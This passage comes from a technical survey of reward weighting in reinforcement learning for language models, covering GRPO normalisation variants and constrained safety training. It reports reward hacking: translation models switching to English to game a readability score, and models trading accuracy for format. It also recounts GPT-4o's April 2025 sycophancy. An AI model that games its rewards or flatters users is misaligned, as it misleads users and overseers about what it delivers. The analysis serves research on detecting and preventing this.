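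The 19.3% depends on how Karwowski and colleagues sampled the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for rewards that people write. Estimating the occupancy measure takes a lot of computation for large networks. They also acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ. The geometry is more widely useful than the rule, because it explains how a proxy can be a good guide for most of training but a bad one at the end.

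### When nobody knows the true weights

All of these definitions require a true objective. A sceptic can object that nobody knows the true weights of punctuality and energy, or of safety and speed, so anyone who calls a trade-off "hacking" is only expressing their preferences.

The objection is correct about some trades, but many can be judged without exact weights. If a point of energy is worth *w* points of punctuality, brisk driving is worth 4 + *w* and slow driving 1 + 3*w*, so the move to slow driving is a loss whenever *w* is below 1.5. People whose values of *w* range from 0.2 to 1.4 disagree widely about how much energy matters, but they all count the move as a loss. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule similarly needs only a limit on how wrong the proxy may be, expressed as an angle.

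An outcome that is worse on one objective and better on none is worse under any positive weights. The robot that parks behind a hedge delivers its parcels later and saves no more energy than before, so everyone who cares about punctuality at all should object. Perfect optimisation of faithfully measured objectives with positive weights never produces such an outcome. When one occurs, the designer can conclude, without deciding on the weights, that the proxy mismeasures or omits something or that learning has not reached the optimum.

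People can also compare whole outcomes when they can't assign weights. Hardly anyone would rather crash for certain than stay parked, and this comparison was enough to show that seven of the nine driving rewards were flawed. The implied crash rate is useful for the same reason. A designer may have no opinion about whether the penalty for a collision should be 150 points or 1,500, but can easily judge whether a crash every 15 km is acceptable.

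Another approach is to agree on the true objective before looking at the agent's behaviour. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, asked three researchers and two practitioners to propose true objectives for 15 environments and revise them over three rounds, until at least 80% rated a definition highly. This prevents critics from choosing the standard after seeing the result. But approval from four people was enough to meet the threshold, and the experts role-played the users and other stakeholders instead of consulting them.

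Knox and colleagues point out that the stakeholders in driving include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and local residents, and that the weight each deserves may differ from place to place. The parcel robot also has several stakeholders. If its operator thinks *w* should be 1 and the city council thinks it should be 2, the move to slow driving is reward hacking by the operator's standard and an improvement by the council's. We can't determine which standard should apply by measuring the robot further.

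## How scale, variance and ease of learning tilt a sum of rewards

Even weights that everyone agrees on may not reflect how strongly each reward affects training. Developers of language models often add up rewards for qualities such as accuracy, format and length, each with a weight of 1. But a reward that differs widely between answers has more effect on what the model learns than one that barely differs, and a reward that is easy to earn takes effect before one that is hard to earn. Researchers have studied both problems mainly in the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

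### The advantage in GRPO

GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a policy-gradient algorithm without a critic. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. If *T<sub>g</sub>* is the sum of all the rewards for answer *g*, the answer's advantage is

$$A_g=\frac{T_g-\operatorname{mean}(T_1,\dots,T_G)}{\operatorname{std}(T_1,\dots,T_G)}.$$

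Four answers with totals of 1, 2, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which the scores hardly differ. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) works out the effect for a single right-or-wrong reward. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The division therefore multiplies the prompt's effect by 2 when *p* is 0.5, and by about 10 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. With large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p* over the prompts instead of the average of *p*. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective.

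### Why a sum follows its most variable part

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage across the model's answers to a prompt. Let σ<sub>i</sub> be the standard deviation of reward *r<sub>i</sub>* and σ that of the total, and assume a very large group. The covariance of *r<sub>i</sub>* with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other rewards. The advantage is the centred total divided by σ, so its covariance with *r<sub>i</sub>* is that sum divided by σ. Since the advantage has a standard deviation of 1, dividing by σ<sub>i</sub> as well gives the correlation:

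$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\operatorname{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}.$$

For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between each reward and the total is σ<sub>i</sub>/σ. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage then depends very little on the first reward. A weight of 5 on a reward with a standard deviation of 1 would have the same effect, so a designer who overlooks a reward's scale weights it unintentionally.

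GRPO divides every advantage in a group by the same σ, so this division is not the cause. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, has the same correlations.

The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is to normalise each reward separately before adding:

$$A_g^{\text{MO}}=\sum_{i}\frac{r_{i,g}-\operatorname{mean}(r_i)}{\operatorname{std}(r_i)}.$$

Each reward now has a standard deviation of 1, so two uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the advantage. Multiplying a reward by 10 before normalisation no longer changes the advantage. This helps when a developer combines ready-made reward models with arbitrary scales, but a developer who wants one reward to count ten times as much must apply that weight after normalisation.

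A reward's correlation with the advantage is an imperfect measure of its influence on what the model learns. Suppose the reward with a standard deviation of 5 is pure noise. Its correlation with the advantage is still 0.98, but its random effects average out over many prompts, so it slows learning without changing the model in any consistent direction. If the spread comes from something the model can control, such as its choice of words, the model will learn to pursue that reward.

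### Two tests of MO-GRPO

The first experiment by Ichihara and colleagues is a one-step bandit problem. The agent repeatedly chooses among 50 actions and receives three rewards, whose noise has standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, respectively. A tenth of the first reward is subtracted from the second. Over 5,000 steps, with eight samples per group and five random seeds, MO-GRPO found a good policy faster than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which learned to optimize the second and third rewards slowly or not at all.

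GRPO did badly in this experiment because noise in the first reward hid the information in the other two. The experiment doesn't show reward hacking, because an action with underlying value μ has average rewards of μ, 0.9μ and μ. The same action is therefore best for all three, and the policy doesn't have to give up one reward to gain another.

In the second experiment, the rewards can conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using BLEURT to reward accuracy and jReadability to reward readability. On the test texts, the Llama model's readability scores varied roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as much as its accuracy scores, depending on the kind of text. If readability varies about 3 times as much as accuracy within a group of answers, and the two rewards are uncorrelated, then the advantage has a correlation of 0.95 with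 readability and 0.32 with accuracy.

Here are the results for Llama. The last column shows how often another language model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the translation to the untrained model's.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With GRPO, the model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One "translation" was a simplified English sentence about how technology has changed our lives. It scored 0.99 for readability and still got 0.57 for accuracy.

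The other models did not fail in this way. GRPO lowered the accuracy score of Sarashina, a Japanese model, from 0.66 to 0.62, but the judge still preferred its translations 66% of the time over those of the untrained model (76.8% for MO-GRPO). A larger 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained readability under GRPO with no loss of accuracy. Ichihara and colleagues used no human judges, so it's unclear how much a reader would notice the smaller differences.

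A test on translation into Chinese separates the effect of scale from that of a faulty reward. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. The share rose to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then closed nearly the whole gap between GRPO and MO-GRPO by repairing the readability reward, adding a large penalty for text that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. GRPO's share of outputs in the wrong language fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2%. For MO-GRPO, that preference rate rose only from 71.7% to 74.0%.

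The model also didn't hack the Japanese readability score when Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and spread once, on older texts, and kept those values throughout training. This method still sums the rewards with fixed weights, so the original failure came from badly chosen weights as well as from a readability formula that accepts English.

### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same normalisation to address a different problem. Suppose GRPO compares two answers on two right-or-wrong rewards, and the worse answer earns neither. The better answer gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In GDPO, its advantage is twice as large when it earns both. GDPO's only addition to MO-GRPO's formula is to normalise the summed advantages over the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow with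 the number of rewards.

Liu and colleagues also argue that GRPO loses information when answers earn the same total in different ways. In their example, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, and GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They say that GDPO avoids this, but it also gives all three zero, because each answer's two normalised rewards are nonzero but cancel exactly when added. Equal treatment is not necessarily a mistake either, since the three answers are equally good if the designer values the two rewards equally.

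In tool-calling tests averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy when trained with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 40.9%, compared with 39.2%. Both models also followed the required format slightly more often with GDPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation didn't help, because the smaller model then never learned the format.

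For mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The next table gives accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult competition, with the share of overlong answers in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
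| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for every model. But all three models solved fewer of these problems than before training, possibly because their answers were so short.

Other groups have found smaller or less consistent gains from GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards. The average share of programs that passed all their tests differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points between GRPO and GDPO at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, repeated the tool-calling task with a newer version of the test. GDPO led by 1.3 points on the smaller model but trailed by 0.7 on the larger. Both groups were promoting methods of their own. By contrast, *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that accuracy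 peaked early and then fell when a model trained on a raw sum of rewards, but stayed at its peak when the algorithm normalised each reward first.

Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, also casts doubt on the idea that rewards need equal influence. It leaves the relative weights of the rewards as the designer set them and changes only the number by which GRPO divides the total, using the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. CorrGRPO had the highest average at all four model sizes, with 51.5% for the largest model compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.

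### Easy rewards come first

Models learn format before accuracy even when both rewards run from 0 to 1, so differences in scale can't explain it. Yuan and colleagues identify two causes of the collapse in their mathematics run, where the total reward rose while accuracy fell. First, under equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format gets the same score as a wrong answer in the right format, so the algorithm treats them alike. Second, the model improves fastest on whichever reward is easiest to earn, and soon produces too few correct answers to learn much about accuracy.

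GRPO makes the second problem worse. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, but four have the right format. If format has a weight of *w*, the total rewards are 0 and *w*, with a standard deviation of *w*/2, so the advantages are −1 and 1 for any positive *w*. The model therefore learns only about format from that question, even if the weight on format is small.

Liu and colleagues found that changing the reward weights had little effect in their mathematics task too. Their models reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

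A reward that counts length only when the answer is correct, so that a short wrong answer earns nothing, worked better. For DeepSeek-R1-7B trained with GDPO, replacing the old reward with this one raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, the new reward raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%. Both gains are larger than the 2.9 points gained by switching from GRPO to GDPO with the old reward.

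### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues leave the rewards alone and change the weights as training proceeds. For each reward, their method tracks the mean μ<sub>i</sub>, the standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub> and the latest change in the mean, Δ<sub>i</sub>, all smoothed over recent steps. It combines them into a priority:

$$U_i=s\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\Big(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\,s\big(-k_p\Delta_i\big),\qquad s(x)=\ln(1+e^x).$$

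Here μ̄ is the average of all the means, and *k<sub>s</sub>*, *k<sub>p</sub>* and λ are settings. The function *s* is always positive and increases with its input, so the first factor is large when a reward lags behind the others, the second when it varies a lot relative to its mean, and the third when it has stopped improving or is getting worse. The method then scales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

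Suppose 30% of answers are correct, 90% have the right format and 90% are short enough, and none of these rates is changing. With *k<sub>s</sub>* = 5 and λ = 1, as in the paper's mathematics runs, accuracy gets a weight of 2.6 and the other two get 0.2 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.4 points, compared with 2 under equal weights of 1. A correct answer that fails both other criteria earns 2.6, compared with 1 under equal weights.

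The table shows averages over three sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-4B, with every score out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 |
| GRPO, double weight on accuracy | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.54 | 86.20 | 85.83 |
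| PPO, equal weights | 54.34 | 53.47 | 55.76 |

GRPO with equal weights left the model worse at mathematics than before training, while adaptive weights made it better. However, format compliance was 70.19 with adaptive weights, compared with 94.36 with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower compliance to a limit of 3,000 tokens per answer. On hard problems the model reasons for longer and often reaches the limit before writing the closing tags, so it loses both the format and length rewards.

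The last two rows suggest that equal weights only partly explain the loss of accuracy. With equal weights, GDPO and PPO lost 3.4 and 1.6 points compared with the untrained model, while GRPO lost 18.4. The figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. The adaptive method also had its best average accuracy, 60.72, at the default settings. Other settings gave between 54.45 and 59.09, and most of these were still above the untrained model.

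Adaptive weights did better still at answering questions with citations, without sacrificing one goal for the other. On a set of 200 open-ended questions, equal weights lowered a Llama model's correctness from 21.67 to 14.83 while raising its citation score from 38.87 to 71.71. Adaptive weights raised the two scores to 65.33 and 76.98. An example from Yuan and colleagues, on another set of questions, shows the shortcut the model had found. The model cited a source that named the person the question asked about, but described a government department instead of giving the name.

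### What the remedies can't fix

For a given prompt, normalisation replaces the designer's weights with weights of 1/σ<sub>i</sub>, which nobody chose. If half of the answers are correct and 99% have the right format, the weights are 2 for accuracy and about 10 for format, so a percentage point of format compliance counts about five times as much as a percentage point of accuracy. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is a poor choice when objectives differ in importance, as safety and style do, or when some reward models are less reliable than others.

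Giving rewards equal influence can also stop learning when they conflict. If two rewards have a correlation of ρ, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with MO-GRPO's advantage, which falls to zero as ρ approaches −1. In a test that combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for keeping to a reference length, GRPO raised a Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores nearly unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider that the right result when both rewards matter, but someone who cared more about the quality of the answers would consider the training wasted.

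Normalisation can also amplify noise. He and colleagues describe four answers scored on two rewards. The model has already mastered the first, so scores on it differ only by random amounts of up to 0.05. On the second, one answer is truly better than the rest. Normalisation turns the random differences of ±0.05 into ±1.41, and the better answer's real advantage into 1.73. If the better answer scored 0.05 below average on the first reward, its total is 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32. A worse answer that scored 0.05 above average on the first reward gets 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.83 and ranks higher.

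SAW weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward the model has already mastered counts for less. Applying SAW to GDPO largely undoes GDPO's normalisation, because GDPO divides by the standard deviation and SAW multiplies by it again, leaving roughly a division by the mean. The cancellation isn't exact because SAW measures the spread over the whole batch and GDPO measures it over each group. The combination improved on GDPO by 0.2 points for one model and 1.0 for the other.

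*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also recommends shifting effort during training towards the objectives with the most room for improvement. But a reward can lag because it is broken. Suppose a third scorer awards a point to 5% of answers at random, while 60% of answers are correct and 90% have the right format. With the same settings as before, Yuan and colleagues' formula gives the random scorer a weight of 2.8 out of a total of 3 and accuracy a weight of 0.2. The random scorer's reward lags, varies a lot relative to its mean and never improves, so all three factors in the formula raise its weight.

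A multiplier in a CMDP rises when an objective violates the budget the designer set, while an adaptive weight rises when an objective lags behind the others. If harmlessness is at 98% and helpfulness at 60%, adaptive weighting moves weight away from harmlessness, even if the developer considers 98% far too low.

Reweighting also doesn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Yuan and colleagues say that their method doesn't validate the rewards and that biases and factual errors in the scorers can still spread through training. In the Chinese translation test, removing the incentive to write in another language required changing the readability reward itself.

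### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

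OpenAI's longer post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the sycophancy to a weakened primary reward signal. It says the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

A new reward can weaken an old one's effect even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and the new reward gives the flattering answer 1.5 points more. Adding the new reward shifts the sum from favouring honesty by 1 point to favouring flattery by 0.5.

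The post-mortem doesn't establish that this is what happened. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't report the weights, measurements of the separate rewards, or the results of retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious test. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Even if the thumbs signal was responsible, rescaling it would help only if its weight was too high, and not if the ratings were too poor a measure of a good answer to use at any meaningful weight. The result fits the definition of reward hacking if OpenAI's published guidelines, which already discouraged sycophancy, count as part of the true objective.

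OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

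## Constraints on harm in the training of language models

When someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is the more helpful answer and a refusal is the safer one. In ordinary RLHF, a rater who compares the two has to pick one, so each rater decides privately how much help outweighs how much harm. The reward model learns an average of these decisions, and it can give the same score to a harmless but useless answer and a useful but dangerous one. The language model may learn to refuse harmless requests if the raters mostly favour caution, or to answer dangerous ones if they mostly favour detail.

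### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness and treated harm as the cost in a CMDP. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as harmful or harmless, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Ranking them separately raised agreement between raters to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

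The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, but rankings alone leave the zero of the scale undefined, and a budget needs a zero. Dai and colleagues therefore also used the labels. For a pair in which answer *w* is more harmful than answer *l*, the cost model minimises

$$-\log\sigma(c_w-c_l)-\log\sigma(s_w c_w)-\log\sigma(s_l c_l),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

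where *c* is an answer's cost and *s* is +1 if the raters labelled the answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two compare each answer with an imaginary one on the border between harmful and harmless, whose cost is zero. An answer with a cost of 2 then has a predicted 88% chance of a harmful label.

The original aim was a cost of at most zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so the mean cost was limited instead. The language model was trained with PPO on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is an adjustable multiplier.

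A limit on the mean cost is weaker here than it was for the parcel robot, because an answer, unlike one of the robot's trips, can have a negative cost. Nine harmless answers with a cost of −2 each offset one harmful answer with a cost of 15, leaving a mean of −0.3.

The experiments used Alpaca-7B, a small model even by 2023 standards. Over three rounds of training, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo ratings based on human comparisons rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to the final model winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. But each round also added new human judgements, and from the second round researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint.

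Dai and colleagues also tested two parts of the method separately. In the first test, conventional RLHF was trained on crowdworkers' single overall preferences between answers from the first round. It made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The second test replaced the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

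In theory, a fixed weight could have matched the multiplier that changed during training. The KL penalty gives each multiplier exactly one best policy, which prevents the ties that made the monitoring task unsolvable with fixed weights. A fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier would therefore have the same best policy as the constrained problem. Either none of the seven fixed weights was close enough to that value, or changing the multiplier during training helped the network reach a better policy.

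### A statistical test on held-out prompts

A model can appear to meet the budget by luck, because training estimates its mean cost from a limited number of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with an algorithm called HC-RLHF, which has three steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
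2. Train a candidate model on the training set, with a stricter limit on cost than the real one.
3. Have the candidate answer the test prompts, and release it only if an upper bound on its mean cost is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The bound comes from Student's *t*-test. If the *m* test answers have an average cost of *c̄* and a standard deviation of *s*, it is

$$U=\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

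where δ is the permitted probability of error and *t* is a quantile of Student's distribution. With δ = 0.1, a standard deviation of 10 and 4,000 test answers, the second term is 0.20. To pass with a limit of zero, the candidate's average cost on the test must therefore be −0.20 or lower. With only 100 test answers, it must be −1.29 or lower.

The theorem guarantees that the probability of releasing a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. If δ is 0.1 and training always produces unsafe candidates, the test could release up to one in ten of them, and every released model would be unsafe. The guarantee therefore doesn't imply that a released model has a 90% chance of being safe. Because the limit applies to the mean cost, the guarantee also doesn't imply that 90% of answers are harmless.

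The proof assumes that the test answers are independent, that their average follows a normal distribution, and that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The second assumption is reasonable for large samples but fails when harm is so rare that the test includes few or no harmful answers. For example, if 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 200, the true mean is 1.01, which is above a limit of zero. But there is a 37% chance that 100 test answers include no harmful ones, and then the measured standard deviation is zero and the model passes. With 4,000 test answers this almost never happens, but the same problem occurs with severe harms that appear about once in 4,000 answers.

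Chittepu and colleagues describe an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the costs have known limits. In the example with 100 answers, it would add 21.6 to the average, so no model could pass.

Another difficulty is that, unlike Dai and colleagues, they trained the cost model only on comparisons, which don't determine where zero lies on the cost scale. The guarantee therefore holds only relative to whatever zero the network happened to learn.

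During training, the stricter limit requires the mean cost plus *K* standard deviations to stay within the threshold, where

$$K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

and *B* is the number of answers in a training batch. The factors 4 and 2 come from trial and error. They compensate for the fact that training checks the constraint many times on the same prompts and so tends to find models that only look safe. With a batch of 64, a standard deviation of 10 and 4,000 test answers, the training limit is 6.9 points below the real one. Penalising the standard deviation also violates monotonicity, as the Cantelli constraint does. With the same numbers, an answer that is already 1.5 standard deviations safer than average loses reward if it becomes safer still.

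In their main experiment on the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and a cost limit of zero. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and all had a mean cost within the limit on a large separate set of prompts. Zero failures in 30 independent runs would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the promised 10%. But since the test never rejected a candidate, the experiment shows only that training with a stricter limit worked, not that the test can catch an unsafe model.

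In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama3.2-3B once for each of five limits. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. HC-RLHF's extra margin in training could explain this difference even if the test had no effect. A fairer comparison would train Safe RLHF with a budget several points below the limit it has to meet.

GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29. The lead in harmlessness is barely distinguishable from chance, and these figures come from one trained model per method. The lead in helpfulness is surprising, because a stricter constraint can only remove policies from the feasible set and so cannot make the best permitted policy more helpful. This lead must come from a difference in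 how well training worked.

### Comparing the whole cost distribution

HC-RLHF gives more certainty about the mean, but the mean may be the wrong statistic. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues replace it with the dominance score described earlier, which averages the new model's improvements over the reference policy across the quantiles of cost. Their algorithm is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It maximises the usual reward with a KL penalty, subject to

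$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

Here *Q*(*q*) is the cost at quantile *q*, *w* is the weight on each quantile, and κ is the minimum score.

RAD calculates this score with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another that minimizes a chosen measure of the change. Here, moving a new cost *x* to a reference cost *y* counts as *y* − *x* if *y* is larger and 0 otherwise. Suppose two answers from the new model have costs of 2 and 8, and two from the reference have costs of 5 and 9. Pairing 2 with 5 and 8 with 9 gives an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, while pairing 2 with 9 and 8 with 5 gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Pairing the costs in order always gives the smallest average, so the score is the improvement at each quantile, averaged over all quantiles.

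Sorting the costs gives the same answer directly, but the transport formulation can be smoothed. RAD slightly favors plans that spread each cost over several partners, so the best plan changes gradually as the costs change, which makes the gradient well defined. It finds the plan with Sinkhorn iterations, which alternately rescale the rows and columns of the table of pairings until both add up to the required totals. The policy-gradient update then adds a bonus to each answer's reward. This bonus counts the quantiles at which the new model beats the reference and whose cost is at least as high as the answer's own, so low-cost answers receive the largest bonuses.

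The weights work as in a spectral risk measure, so the developer can put all the weight on the worst answers, as CVaR does, or increase it gradually. In the experiments, for example, exponential weights give the highest quantile about 20 times as much weight as the lowest.

Because the constraint is relative, it also works when the cost scale has no meaningful zero. Adding 5 to every cost shifts both distributions equally and leaves the score unchanged.

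### A constraint that counts only improvements

A model can pass RAD's constraint even if its tail is much worse than the reference's, as policy B did with policy A as the reference. Suppose every answer from the reference has a cost of 0, while the new model's answers have a cost of −12 in 95% of cases and 100 in the other 5%. The improvement is 12 points at 95% of the quantiles and counts as zero at the rest, so with equal weights the score is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4. This passes the threshold of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, although the average cost of the worst 5% of answers rises from 0 to 100.

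The severity of those answers does not affect the score, which would still be 11.4 if their cost were 1,000. Making them rarer raises the score, so the constraint discourages them somewhat while the model is below the threshold. But helpfulness training may reward a full answer to a dangerous request, and once an answer is worse than the reference at its quantile, the constraint adds no further penalty for making it more harmful.

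The paper gives the condition under which a risk measure must improve. Let ρ be the spectral risk measure with weights *w*, and let *V* be the reverse violation, the weighted average amount by which the new model's cost is above the reference's. Then

$$\rho(C_{\text{new}})\le\rho(C_{\text{ref}})-\kappa+V.$$

The risk is certain to fall by κ if *V* is zero, and by some amount if *V* is less than κ. In the example, *V* is 0.05 × 100 = 5 with equal weights, so the mean must fall by at least 5. It falls by 6.4, to −6.4. This guarantee does not extend to the tail, because equal weights control only the mean.

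Weighting only the tail reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With CVaR weights on the worst tenth of answers, the same model scores 0.5 × 12 = 6 and fails. If its harmless answers had a cost of −21 instead of −12, it would score 10.5 and pass, even though its CVaR would be 39.5, compared with 0 for the reference.

RAD with equal weights is laxer than Safe RLHF with a comparable budget. The score equals the fall in mean cost plus the reverse violation, so any model that lowers the mean by 10 scores at least 10, but a model can score 10 without lowering the mean that much. The model in the first example satisfies RAD but would violate a Safe RLHF budget of −10, since its mean cost is only −6.4. For the same reason, an ordinary limit on CVaR is stricter than RAD with CVaR weights.

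Chittepu and colleagues write that reverse violations typically approach zero as training converges. This may be true of their runs, but the constraint doesn't enforce it, and they report only the score minus the reverse violation in their main results. Requiring the reverse violation to stay close to zero as well, the option mentioned earlier, would exclude both examples.

### What RAD achieved

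Chittepu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. The reference's mean cost was close to 0, so they compared RAD at κ = 10 with Safe RLHF at a budget of −10. They trained each version three times.

The second column of the table shows the share of safe answers to test prompts from BeaverTails, as judged by the cost model used in training. The other columns show GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of each version of RAD with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. HarmBench was not used in training.

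| Quantile weights in RAD | Safe answers | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: tie | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| VaR (around the 0.9 quantile) | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR (worst tenth) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
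| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the reference model. Chittepu and colleagues say that RAD consistently produced more safe answers than both, but the RAD versions with equal and VaR weights produced fewer than Safe RLHF. These two versions also varied the most between runs, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 percentage points.

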